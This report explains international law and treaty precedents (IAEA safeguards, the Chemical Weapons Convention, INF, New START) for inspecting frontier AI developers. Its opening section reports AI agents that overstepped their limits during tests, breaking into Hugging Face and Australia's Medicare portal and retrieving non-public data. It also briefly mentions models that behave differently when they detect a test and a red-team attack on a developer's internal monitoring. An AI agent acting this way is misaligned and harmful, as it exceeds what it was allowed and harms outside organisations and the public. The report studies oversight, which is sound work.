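# International Inspection and Audit of Frontier AI Developers: The Legal Mechanisms

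## Why an international inspector needs permission

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what matters for safety happens inside them, where staff train, test and use models before the public sees them. In many other hazardous or sensitive industries, outsiders carry out on-site checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing as examples, along with the international safeguards that stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. No international body has a comparable right to inspect an AI developer, and no treaty on AI creates one. This gap has begun to matter because AI systems that a company runs in one country have started to cause harm in others.

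In July 2026, during an internal test, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another US company. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, step by step. The US broadcaster VOA cites a Reuters figure of nearly 700 agents involved. Another incident crossed a border. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline built from documents tabled in parliament, reports that the company had documented the incident internally by 12 August but told Australia only on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information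 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at least five Australian federal and state government websites were affected, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents. Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, have also broken into outside organisations during tests.

Australia could only ask for information and cooperation. Its signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's Australian team for context on 16 September, and the next day helped arrange a call, to be held five days later, with the company's security team in San Francisco. A Senate inquiry invited the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to a hearing on 1 October. Neither attended, and both companies cited short notice, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026).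 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a different parliamentary committee on 6 October, where he apologised and agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described, but it had no right to inspect OpenAI's logs.

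### The Lotus rule

The rule behind this comes from a court case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him for what he had done aboard a French ship. The two governments agreed to put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

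France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the trial, while Turkey argued that it could hold the trial unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, finding that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to people, property and acts outside their territory. Judge Moore, who wrote separately, counted a seven-to-five majority for the narrower point that no rule reserves collision cases to the country of the ship at fault.

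In the same judgment, the Court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. Lawyers now call the power to make law prescriptive jurisdiction, and it can extend to conduct abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to act on that law physically or coercively, by arrest, search, seizure or forced entry, and it stops at the border. Turkey could arrest Lieutenant Demons because he was in Constantinople. Had the *Lotus* sailed straight home, Turkey could still have charged him, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

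Scholars have disputed the *Lotus* case ever since. *Lotus, que de sottises on profère en ton nom!* (roughly, "Lotus, what nonsense people talk in your name!") ranks it among the world court's most controversial rulings, perhaps the most controversial of all. In *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, the Japanese scholar Kentaro Wani (和仁, 2026) re-examines the principle for which the judgment is famous, that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. That dispute is about how freely states may legislate. The ban on enforcement abroad, which is the rule that affects an inspector, is widely accepted.

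Applied to the Medicare breach, the rule lets Australia make it an offence to run an AI agent that breaks into an Australian government server, wherever the company is based. In 1927 the Court treated the deaths aboard the *Boz-Kourt* as effects felt on Turkish territory, and a break-in at a government portal in Australia looks like an easier case. The Australian government is examining whether the breach violated existing Australian law, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. It can question people in Australia and regulate what companies sell there, but it cannot send officers into a San Francisco office to copy logs, and an Australian summons has no force of its own in California.

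Unlike an international inspector, a California court can order a company within its jurisdiction to hand over records, and can punish it for refusing. The state's attorney general has sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

An international organisation would face the same obstacle as Australia. It has no territory or police, and it has only the powers that states have given it. But under the *Lotus* judgment, a permissive rule can come from custom or from a convention (a treaty), and a treaty clause that admits inspectors is such a rule.

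### Two permissions

A treaty binds the states that join it, not the companies within them. The Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned in 1927 that international law governs relations between independent states, and that its rules bind them because they have accepted them. Suppose the United States promised by treaty to let inspectors into its AI laboratories, and a company then refused to admit them. The United States would be in breach of the treaty, but the company would have broken no law unless US law separately required it to let them in.

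The same problem has already appeared in an arrangement that involves no inspection. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China and technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require their companies to report serious incidents. Without such systems, neither government can be sure of having anything to pass on.

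An inspector sent by a foreign state or an international body needs permission from the host state, where the developer or its facility is located. In practice, the inspector also needs the company's permission. The host state can pass a law compelling the company to comply, but the company's active help still matters far more in an AI laboratory than at a missile silo, where an inspector can learn a good deal by counting. In a laboratory, the evidence is spread across computer systems that only the staff know well. When OpenAI looked for past incidents, it had to search about 50 petabytes of data. Its own AI models did much of the reading on around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A visiting team could not repeat that search without the company's computers and staff.

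Where access depends only on the company's agreement, the company also decides what inspectors may examine. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research. It asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), shows that the company had missed signs of trouble weeks before the breach, so at least some of them fell outside those dates. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the narrow scope, such as speed, but an investigator with a right of entry would have chosen which dates to examine.

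### Routes to consent

States and companies in other fields have given outsiders permission in several ways:

- By treaty, in advance. States agree once that inspectors may come later, on terms the treaty fixes. Lawyers call this standing consent, and it is how the Chemical Weapons Convention works.
- As a condition of membership. A state that wants the benefits of an international organisation accepts the organisation's audits along with them, as states do in civil aviation.
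- As a condition of market access. A company that wants to sell in a country opens its plant to that country's inspectors, even when the plant is abroad. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign drug factories on this footing.
- By ad hoc invitation. A government asks outsiders in for one occasion, often after an accident or an accusation, and sets the terms itself.
- By contract with the company. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in late 2026 are of this type, and so far voluntary access of this sort is most of what AI developers offer.

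Private assessors, foreign officials and treaty inspectors differ in whose agreement they need. A private assessor with a contract needs little from the host state except that it not interfere. Foreign officials who inspect a plant as a condition of market access cannot force the company to admit them, since it can refuse and lose the market, but the host state still has to tolerate the visit. Treaty inspectors first need the host state's consent, and they gain access to the company through the state.

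Treaties, invitations, contracts and conditions on market access also differ in when consent is given and what happens if it is withdrawn. A government that signs a treaty consents before it knows which building an inspector will ask to see ten years later, and if it then refuses, it breaks a legal promise and the other parties know it. Whoever invites inspectors usually has a fair idea of what they will find. Consent given by contract can end when the contract expires. Conditions on market access require no negotiation between states, so they are the quickest route for a country with many customers, but they have no effect on a developer that doesn't want to sell there.

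The one exception is that the United Nations Security Council can order a state to admit inspectors without its consent, as it did with Iraq in 1991 after the Gulf War. Even this power rests on consent, though only loosely, because states accept the Council's powers when they join the UN. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such an order, including the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based.

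### What outsiders come to do, and what they can see

Permission must also specify the activity it allows, and discussions of AI oversight often confuse three activities. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a structured assessment of whether an organisation's controls and claims meet a stated standard. Illinois' SB 315, for instance, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. An inspection checks facts against a declared rule, on site or remotely, with a right to see places, records or systems. A model can do well in every evaluation while its developer runs it internally with monitoring that doesn't work.

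How much an outsider can establish depends on the level of access. At the lowest level, called black-box access, the outsider can only send the model inputs and study the outputs, usually through the kind of interface that paying customers use. This can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is poor at showing that a model lacks one, since a different question might have revealed it. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* counts black-box access as the minimum for a serious assessment and says that outsiders often get no more than that, at the developer's discretion.

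White-box access adds the model's internals, which are its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), its architecture, and its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it works). An assessor with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then test what it can do, or search the activations for signs that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Grey-box access opens only some of these internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* pairs each level of access with a corresponding amount of background information, and suggests that the fullest level might suit models that mark a sudden jump in capability or whose release depends on the test results. Companies have reason to hesitate before granting white-box access, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

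Australia could not have learned from either of these what happened on 19 June. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so questioning the public product would have tested a different system. The weights would be useful for showing how the model tends to behave, but they don't record what it did on a given morning.

An outsider inspecting a frontier AI developer needs what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls outside-the-box access, which covers material beyond the model itself, such as source code, training data and internal test results. Charnock and colleagues also include the live infrastructure, staff and documents. Agent logs and incident reports can establish what happened and when the company knew. With access to the monitoring systems, an inspector can check whether they catch harmful behaviour, and interviews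 can reveal whether anyone acts on the alarms. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A later visit to OpenAI by METR and Redwood lasted six days and gave the investigators less to work with. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

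A visitor is also most likely to see trade secrets by accident at this deepest level. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose to manage it with supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, limits on what evaluators may take off site, vetting, and a cooling-off period in evaluators' contracts.

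## How arms control treaties give inspectors a right of entry

Arms control treaties contain the most detailed forms of standing consent that states have accepted. Each treaty specifies what must happen before inspectors may come, how much notice the host state gets, whether anyone can stop the visit, and what the inspectors may see. The oldest large system still running covers nuclear material and relies more on bookkeeping than on surprise inspections.

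### Nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state concludes its own agreement with the agency, based on the IAEA template *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The agency may use them only to verify that none of the material goes into nuclear explosives.

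The state first sets up a national accounting system, divides its nuclear plants into accounting zones, and records what enters and leaves each one. It declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility in an initial report to the agency. Inspectors then compare these records with what is physically there, taking their own measurements. Finally, the agency reports how much material is unaccounted for in each zone over a given period, with a margin of error.

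Until the state and the agency have settled the detailed arrangements for each plant, the agency makes ad hoc inspections. Inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or a related inspection, indicates nuclear material. They can also use an ad hoc inspection to check material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived.

Once the arrangements are in place, routine inspections begin, and access narrows to the accounting records and the "strategic points" named in the arrangements. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice at most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at most others. The agency may also make some routine visits unannounced, choosing them by random sampling. A reactor can receive at most one sixth of a person-year of routine inspection annually, and a facility with very little material can receive at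 most one visit a year. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so they must ask when they need something done, such as opening a valve.

The third procedure, the special inspection, is for cases where the agency decides that the state's information is inadequate. It covers extra visits or places outside the agreed points. INFCIRC/153 provides for this access only after consultation and "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, either side can take the dispute to arbitration. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of a few dozen member states, can also declare that action by the state is essential and urgent, and call on it to comply at once. If the agency still cannot verify that no material has gone missing, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. These steps put considerable pressure on the state, but none of them allows an inspector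 to enter an undeclared building over its objection.

A system of this kind works well against a state that diverts material from a declared plant, but badly against one that builds a second plant and declares nothing. Iraq did roughly that, and the extent of its secret weapons programme became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, which Powell (2002) submitted as US secretary of state, the agency's staff then worked for four years on a Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which its Board approved in 1997. States can add the protocol to their existing agreements.

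Under the protocol a state declares much more, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and exports of specialised goods. The agency also gains a right called complementary access, but may not use it to check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It needs a purpose, such as assuring itself that a site holds no undeclared material or resolving an inconsistency in the state's declarations.

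IAEA inspectors generally give 24 hours' notice, but only two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for certain visits to declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The two-hour rule applies when inspectors are already visiting a site and want to see another building there, which leaves little time to empty it. The UK government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005) sets the same notice periods. Under it, the IAEA gives its reasons in writing and normally lets the state explain an inconsistency before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

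A state must give the IAEA access to any place on a declared nuclear site. Elsewhere in the country, the agency may name any location for environmental sampling, but a state that is "unable" to provide access need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or by other means. Inspectors may therefore be unable to enter a suspicious building if it is not on a nuclear site. IAEA guidance for states reproduces both clauses.

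States can also object to individual inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to reply. If the state objects, then or later, the agency must propose somebody else. Under the UK protocol, by contrast, an inspector counts as accepted unless the government objects within three months. A state may have good reason to object, since inspectors can be spies, but it could also use the veto to keep out the people who know most about its programme. INFCIRC/153 therefore lets the agency's director general refer repeated refusals to the Board.

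These obligations bind states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so neither has a legal obligation to accept safeguards. The United States accepts them under a voluntary offer, and its version of the Additional Protocol has a national security exclusion that it may invoke at its sole discretion. According to Powell, the original US offer was critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan, which worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their secrets while American firms escaped inspection. The system most often proposed as a model for AI has therefore never required either of the two leading AI powers to accept the safeguards that Japan accepts.

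### Chemical weapons, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all its members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. Many take place in ordinary chemical plants, because the ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make products such as pesticides, plastics and ink.

Routine inspection again starts from declarations. Each government collects figures from its companies and research institutions and sends them to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* lists the deadlines. Figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the most dangerous group of chemicals, Schedule 1, are due at least 90 days before the year begins, and plans for Schedules 2 and 3, which have wider commercial uses,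 at least 60 days before. The OPCW then selects plants to visit, giving 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 plants and 120 hours for Schedule 3. Officials of the host state escort the inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention instructs its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and to clear up any doubts that arise during the visit.

For undeclared sites, the convention provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Article IX, reproduced in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows any party to request an inspection of "any facility or location" under another party's jurisdiction or control, and the other party must permit it. This covers military bases, government laboratories and private companies' warehouses.

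The detailed timetable is in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, available as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It has to name the country, the point of entry, and the size and type of site. It must also cite the provisions it thinks the other state has broken and supply the information behind its suspicion. The Director-General acknowledges receipt within an hour. After that:

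- The Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It needs three quarters of all its members, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes.
- At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry, the Director-General tells the accused state which site they want to see.
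- The inspectors arrive at the point of entry, which starts the main clock at hour 0.
- By hour 12, the state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- By hour 24, it either accepts the perimeter that the accuser drew around the site or proposes another, which has to enclose the whole of the first.
- By hour 36, it must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter, or by hour 24 if the site is a declared one. They can start work outside it immediately, filming the exits, checking departing vehicles, and taking air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide.
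- If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate for 72 hours, after which the state's version stands.
- By hour 108 at the latest, the state must give access inside the perimeter originally requested.
- The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

With the minimum notice, a state can hold inspectors outside an undeclared site for five days after it learns where they are going. For at least the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves. For up to another day, the only record may be the state's own. Even after the inspectors take over monitoring the exits, they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. The drafters were thinking of drums, reactors and contaminated soil, which are hard to move or clean quickly. A similar delay would do much more damage where the evidence fits on a hard drive.

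The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The accused state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days and can ask for unrelated secrets to stay inside the OPCW's secretariat. The inspectors must assess in the report how much access and cooperation they received, so obstruction becomes one of the findings. The Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council considers whether it should pay some of the cost.

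### Why no state has ever requested one

No state has ever used this procedure. The United States has publicly accused other parties of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking it at the Guantanamo Bay naval base, but neither asked for an inspection.

Several features of the procedure help to explain this. A state that suspects another usually relies on intelligence, and to request an inspection it must supply appropriate information to a council of 41 governments, some of them friendly to the accused. Doing so could expose a source. The inspection might also find nothing. Given the delays, that result would not prove innocence, but the accused state would certainly claim that it did, and the accuser would face questions about whether it had abused the procedure. The accused state could also easily retaliate, since every party has the same right to request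 inspections and most large states have sites they would rather not open. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states have tended not to use challenge rights when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron.

States also have options short of a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, a state can demand an explanation from another, which has ten days to answer, and can take the matter to the Executive Council if the answer is inadequate. A government can also invite the OPCW into its own territory. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked OPCW experts to take samples in England and did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

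The value of the unused right is hard to judge. It may have deterred some violations, and a perfect deterrent would also go unused. But successful deterrence is hard to reconcile with the standing accusations, since the accusers believed that violations were taking place and still did not request an inspection. Some officials and outside analysts warned years ago that the provision would lose all political credibility, and with it any deterrent effect, if nobody used it soon.

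### The Test-Ban Treaty, where a vote starts the inspection

Parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion (Tractatenblad, 1997). If one party suspects another of a test, it can request an on-site inspection. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours.

The difference is clearest when members abstain. Stopping an inspection in the chemical weapons council takes 31 of 41 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. In the test-ban council, 22 abstentions are enough to prevent an inspection. Many governments prefer to stay out of a quarrel between two others, so the test-ban rule favors the accused state.

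In exchange, an approved inspection can last up to 130 days, with a first period of up to 60 days and a possible extension of 70, while the team looks for the site of an underground explosion. No such inspection has taken place, because the treaty has not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified.

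### Managed access

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work War on the Rocks summarises in an article on verifying AI limits, argue that arms control is so rare because inspections can reveal too much. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can show it where to strike that rival in a later war. The problem is worst in facilities where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

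Managed access is a set of negotiated limits on what inspectors see, intended to protect secrets while still letting inspectors check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out these limits most explicitly. Before inspectors enter a room, the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present. It can offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings, or rooms within a building, and see only those. In exceptional cases, it may allow only one inspector into an area.

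A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It must allow the greatest access it can, taking account of its constitution's rules on property and searches, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation.

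The nuclear rules are similar. Article 7 of the UK government's protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, and keep knowledge useful for bomb-making from spreading. These arrangements must not prevent the agency from resolving its question. The older INFCIRC/153 addresses the same problem by letting a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where the agency can read them without taking them away.

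The weak point is the phrase "every reasonable effort", because a state can make that effort and still leave the question open. Inspectors can record that they were not satisfied, but a council of governments decides what this means.

How well managed access works also depends on the kind of evidence inspectors need. At a chemical plant, an inspector can confirm that a covered machine is not a chemical reactor without learning what it is, and a sample can reveal a nerve agent and nothing else about the plant. But if an AI developer logged off and covered its computers, inspectors would have very little left to inspect. The developer could more easily use the older method from nuclear inspections, by letting inspectors read logs or test a model on its premises without taking copies.

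### Two states inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about whether to admit each other's inspectors. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

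War on the Rocks notes that the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, although the episode is often told as a treaty lost over four inspections. It adds that neither number came from a technical calculation. Each was a political judgement that weighed how much uncertainty a government could accept against how much spying it would tolerate. If the number had been the only obstacle, five would have been an obvious compromise. Still, the quota made the disagreement visible, and underground tests were left out of the treaty because the two sides could not agree on an inspection system.

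The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, was the breakthrough. Each side could make short-notice inspections at the other's listed sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile plants.

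The Americans chose a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, because it was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and one stage of the SS-25 looked from the outside like a stage of the banned SS-20. A sealed canister leaving the gate could have held either missile, so the inspectors lived beside the plant and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a banned one. Up to eight times a year, they could have a canister opened. They did not need to enter the production halls, because every finished missile had to leave through the gate. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing missiles. The arrangement lasted thirteen years.

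New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. It had no resident monitors, but each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and eight at places with only non-deployed systems. The visiting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

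Neither treaty had a council that could approve or stop an inspection, so each side decided when and where to inspect, within its quota. Much of the enforcement came from reciprocity, because a government that refused inspectors could expect the other to do the same. Missiles are also easy to count, which helped. In work that War on the Rocks also describes, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, immobile and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology, where a single fermenter could produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

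### How the designs compare

In the table, "who can block it" means who can lawfully prevent the visit.

| Procedure | Trigger | Notice | Who can block it | Who inspects | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | None needed | 24 hours or a week; some visits unannounced | Nobody, though the state can reject individual inspectors | IAEA staff | Access only to agreed points and records |
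| IAEA special inspection | IAEA finds the state's information inadequate | Set during consultation | The state, subject to arbitration or a Board demand | IAEA staff | Access agreed case by case |
| IAEA complementary access | A question about a declaration, or a check for undeclared activity | 24 hours; two hours during a visit to the same site | Nobody on a nuclear site; elsewhere the state may offer a substitute | IAEA staff | Managed access |
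| Chemical weapons, routine | None needed | 48 or 120 hours for Schedule 2 and 3 plants | Nobody | OPCW staff | Escorts and confidentiality rules |
| Chemical weapons, challenge | Another party's request | At least 12 hours before arrival | Three quarters of the Executive Council | OPCW staff, with no nationals of either state | Managed access |
| Test-Ban Treaty (not in force) | Another party's request and 30 of 51 votes | At least 24 hours before arrival | 22 council members who do not vote in favour | The treaty organisation's inspectors | Managed access |
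| INF resident monitoring (ended) | None; continuous | None | Nobody | The other party | Inspectors stay at the gates |
| New START inspection (expired) | The other party's choice, up to 18 a year | At least 32 hours before arrival | Nobody, within the quota | The other party | Covers over warheads |

A dataset from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, shows how typical these examples are. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that bilateral treaties use inspectors from the parties 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, against 4.9 percent for bilateral ones. They give two reasons for the gap. Two governments can organise visits to each other, but among a hundred governments the number of possible pairs becomes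 unmanageable. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The same figures show that about half of multilateral treaties do not use institutional inspectors. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, the main parties send their own observers into one another's research stations. The bilateral figure also draws on narrow experience, because many of the best-known bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow. Other pairs of states might not choose what these two nuclear rivals of similar strength were willing to accept.

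Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring (cameras, seals and sensors) at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. An institution that lasts for decades can afford to build such a network. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén et al.), and it could hardly do so with visits alone.

The last finding concerns national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Some treaties forbid the parties to interfere with one another's satellites or to hide things from them, which amounts to consent to inspection from above. In the dataset, all ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. But the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, has both kinds of clause in Article XV, so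 another multilateral treaty that protected national monitoring would have at least one precedent.

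## How a treaty duty reaches a private company

Inspection treaties bind governments, but companies that are not parties to those treaties own many of the sites that inspectors need to see. Chemical firms are the closest precedent for private AI developers, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects their plants. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to apply the convention's prohibitions to people and companies on its territory, and to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

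The United States did this through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of October 1998, about eighteen months after the convention took effect. The act makes the State Department the national authority, according to its text in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads the inspections of private plants.

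### From The Hague to the factory gate

BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* sets out what happens when the OPCW picks an American plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical. The OPCW gives the State Department 48 hours' notice. Within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, the department faxes the owner a written notice with the inspectors' names and the basis for choosing the site. BIS separately asks the company whether it consents, and seeks a warrant if the company has not agreed within four hours.

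BIS can also send an advance team, usually a day or two after the OPCW's notification, to help the company prepare at no charge. American escorts always accompany the inspectors. Under the U.S. Code, no OPCW inspection may take place in the country without the national authority's authorisation, and an FBI agent must accompany every team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency may not take part. That ban should reassure a company that a chemical weapons inspection won't become an environmental or safety inspection, but its protection is limited because the 1998 act also allows the government to pass confidential business information to other federal agencies enforcing any other law.

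At the plant, the company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They then look at the production equipment and, where necessary, at storage areas, laboratories and waste handling. They can take photographs, interview staff, ask for samples, and read production records going back to the start of the previous calendar year. If the company objects to a request to see a room or a record, the American official in charge of the escorts decides whether the request is reasonable. A Schedule 2 inspection lasts at most 96 hours and a Schedule 3 inspection at most 24, unless that official agrees to more time. Within a day of finishing, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the escorts and the company. The company can comment later on the final report.

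Inspectors can count on finding these records because American law requires the company to keep them. If an AI developer routinely deleted its agent logs after a month, inspectors could not read older ones, however broad their right of entry.

The U.S. Code also bars chemical inspections from extending to financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the convention requires it. Chemical inspectors can usually do their work without a company's research files. In an AI company, however, "research data" might include training logs and safety test results, which are much of what an inspector would want to see, so a law on AI could not simply copy this list.

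### Consent or a warrant

An owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The United States can negotiate a detailed agreement with the OPCW about how to inspect a particular plant, but even this agreement cannot limit the owner's right to refuse.

If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies to a federal judge for an administrative warrant. The government does not have to suspect the company of anything. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the convention is in force, that the plant is of a type the convention covers, and that the OPCW selected it by the agreed method. For Schedule 3 plants, the method is a random draw weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about the declared sites. If the affidavit covers all the required points, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. The company normally doesn't take part in the hearing.

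The same statute makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse an inspection that it authorises. Since a company also has the right to withhold consent, it seems that it may insist on a warrant but must then comply with it. Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $25,000 for each violation, and each day of refusal is a separate violation. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $48,119 by July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999). At that rate, a year of refusal would cost about $17.6 million, which a large company could afford. But a rich company could not simply pay to keep inspectors out, because a knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison and the government can ask a court to order compliance.

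The rule is stricter for challenge inspections. If the owner withholds consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. The judge sees the accusing state's reasons along with any other evidence of a crime. A state that relies on secret intelligence may not want to disclose enough evidence to persuade an American judge. The United States could then owe the OPCW access that its own courts would not authorise. The convention makes some allowance for constitutional rules on searches, but no challenge inspection has tested how far that allowance extends.

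These procedures follow from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; the agency's selection process had picked it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with him by five votes to three, although the law at issue allowed inspections without a warrant. The Court also made such warrants fairly easy to get. The agency does not need evidence that a particular business has broken the law if it can show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The affidavit for a routine chemical inspection follows this reasoning closely.

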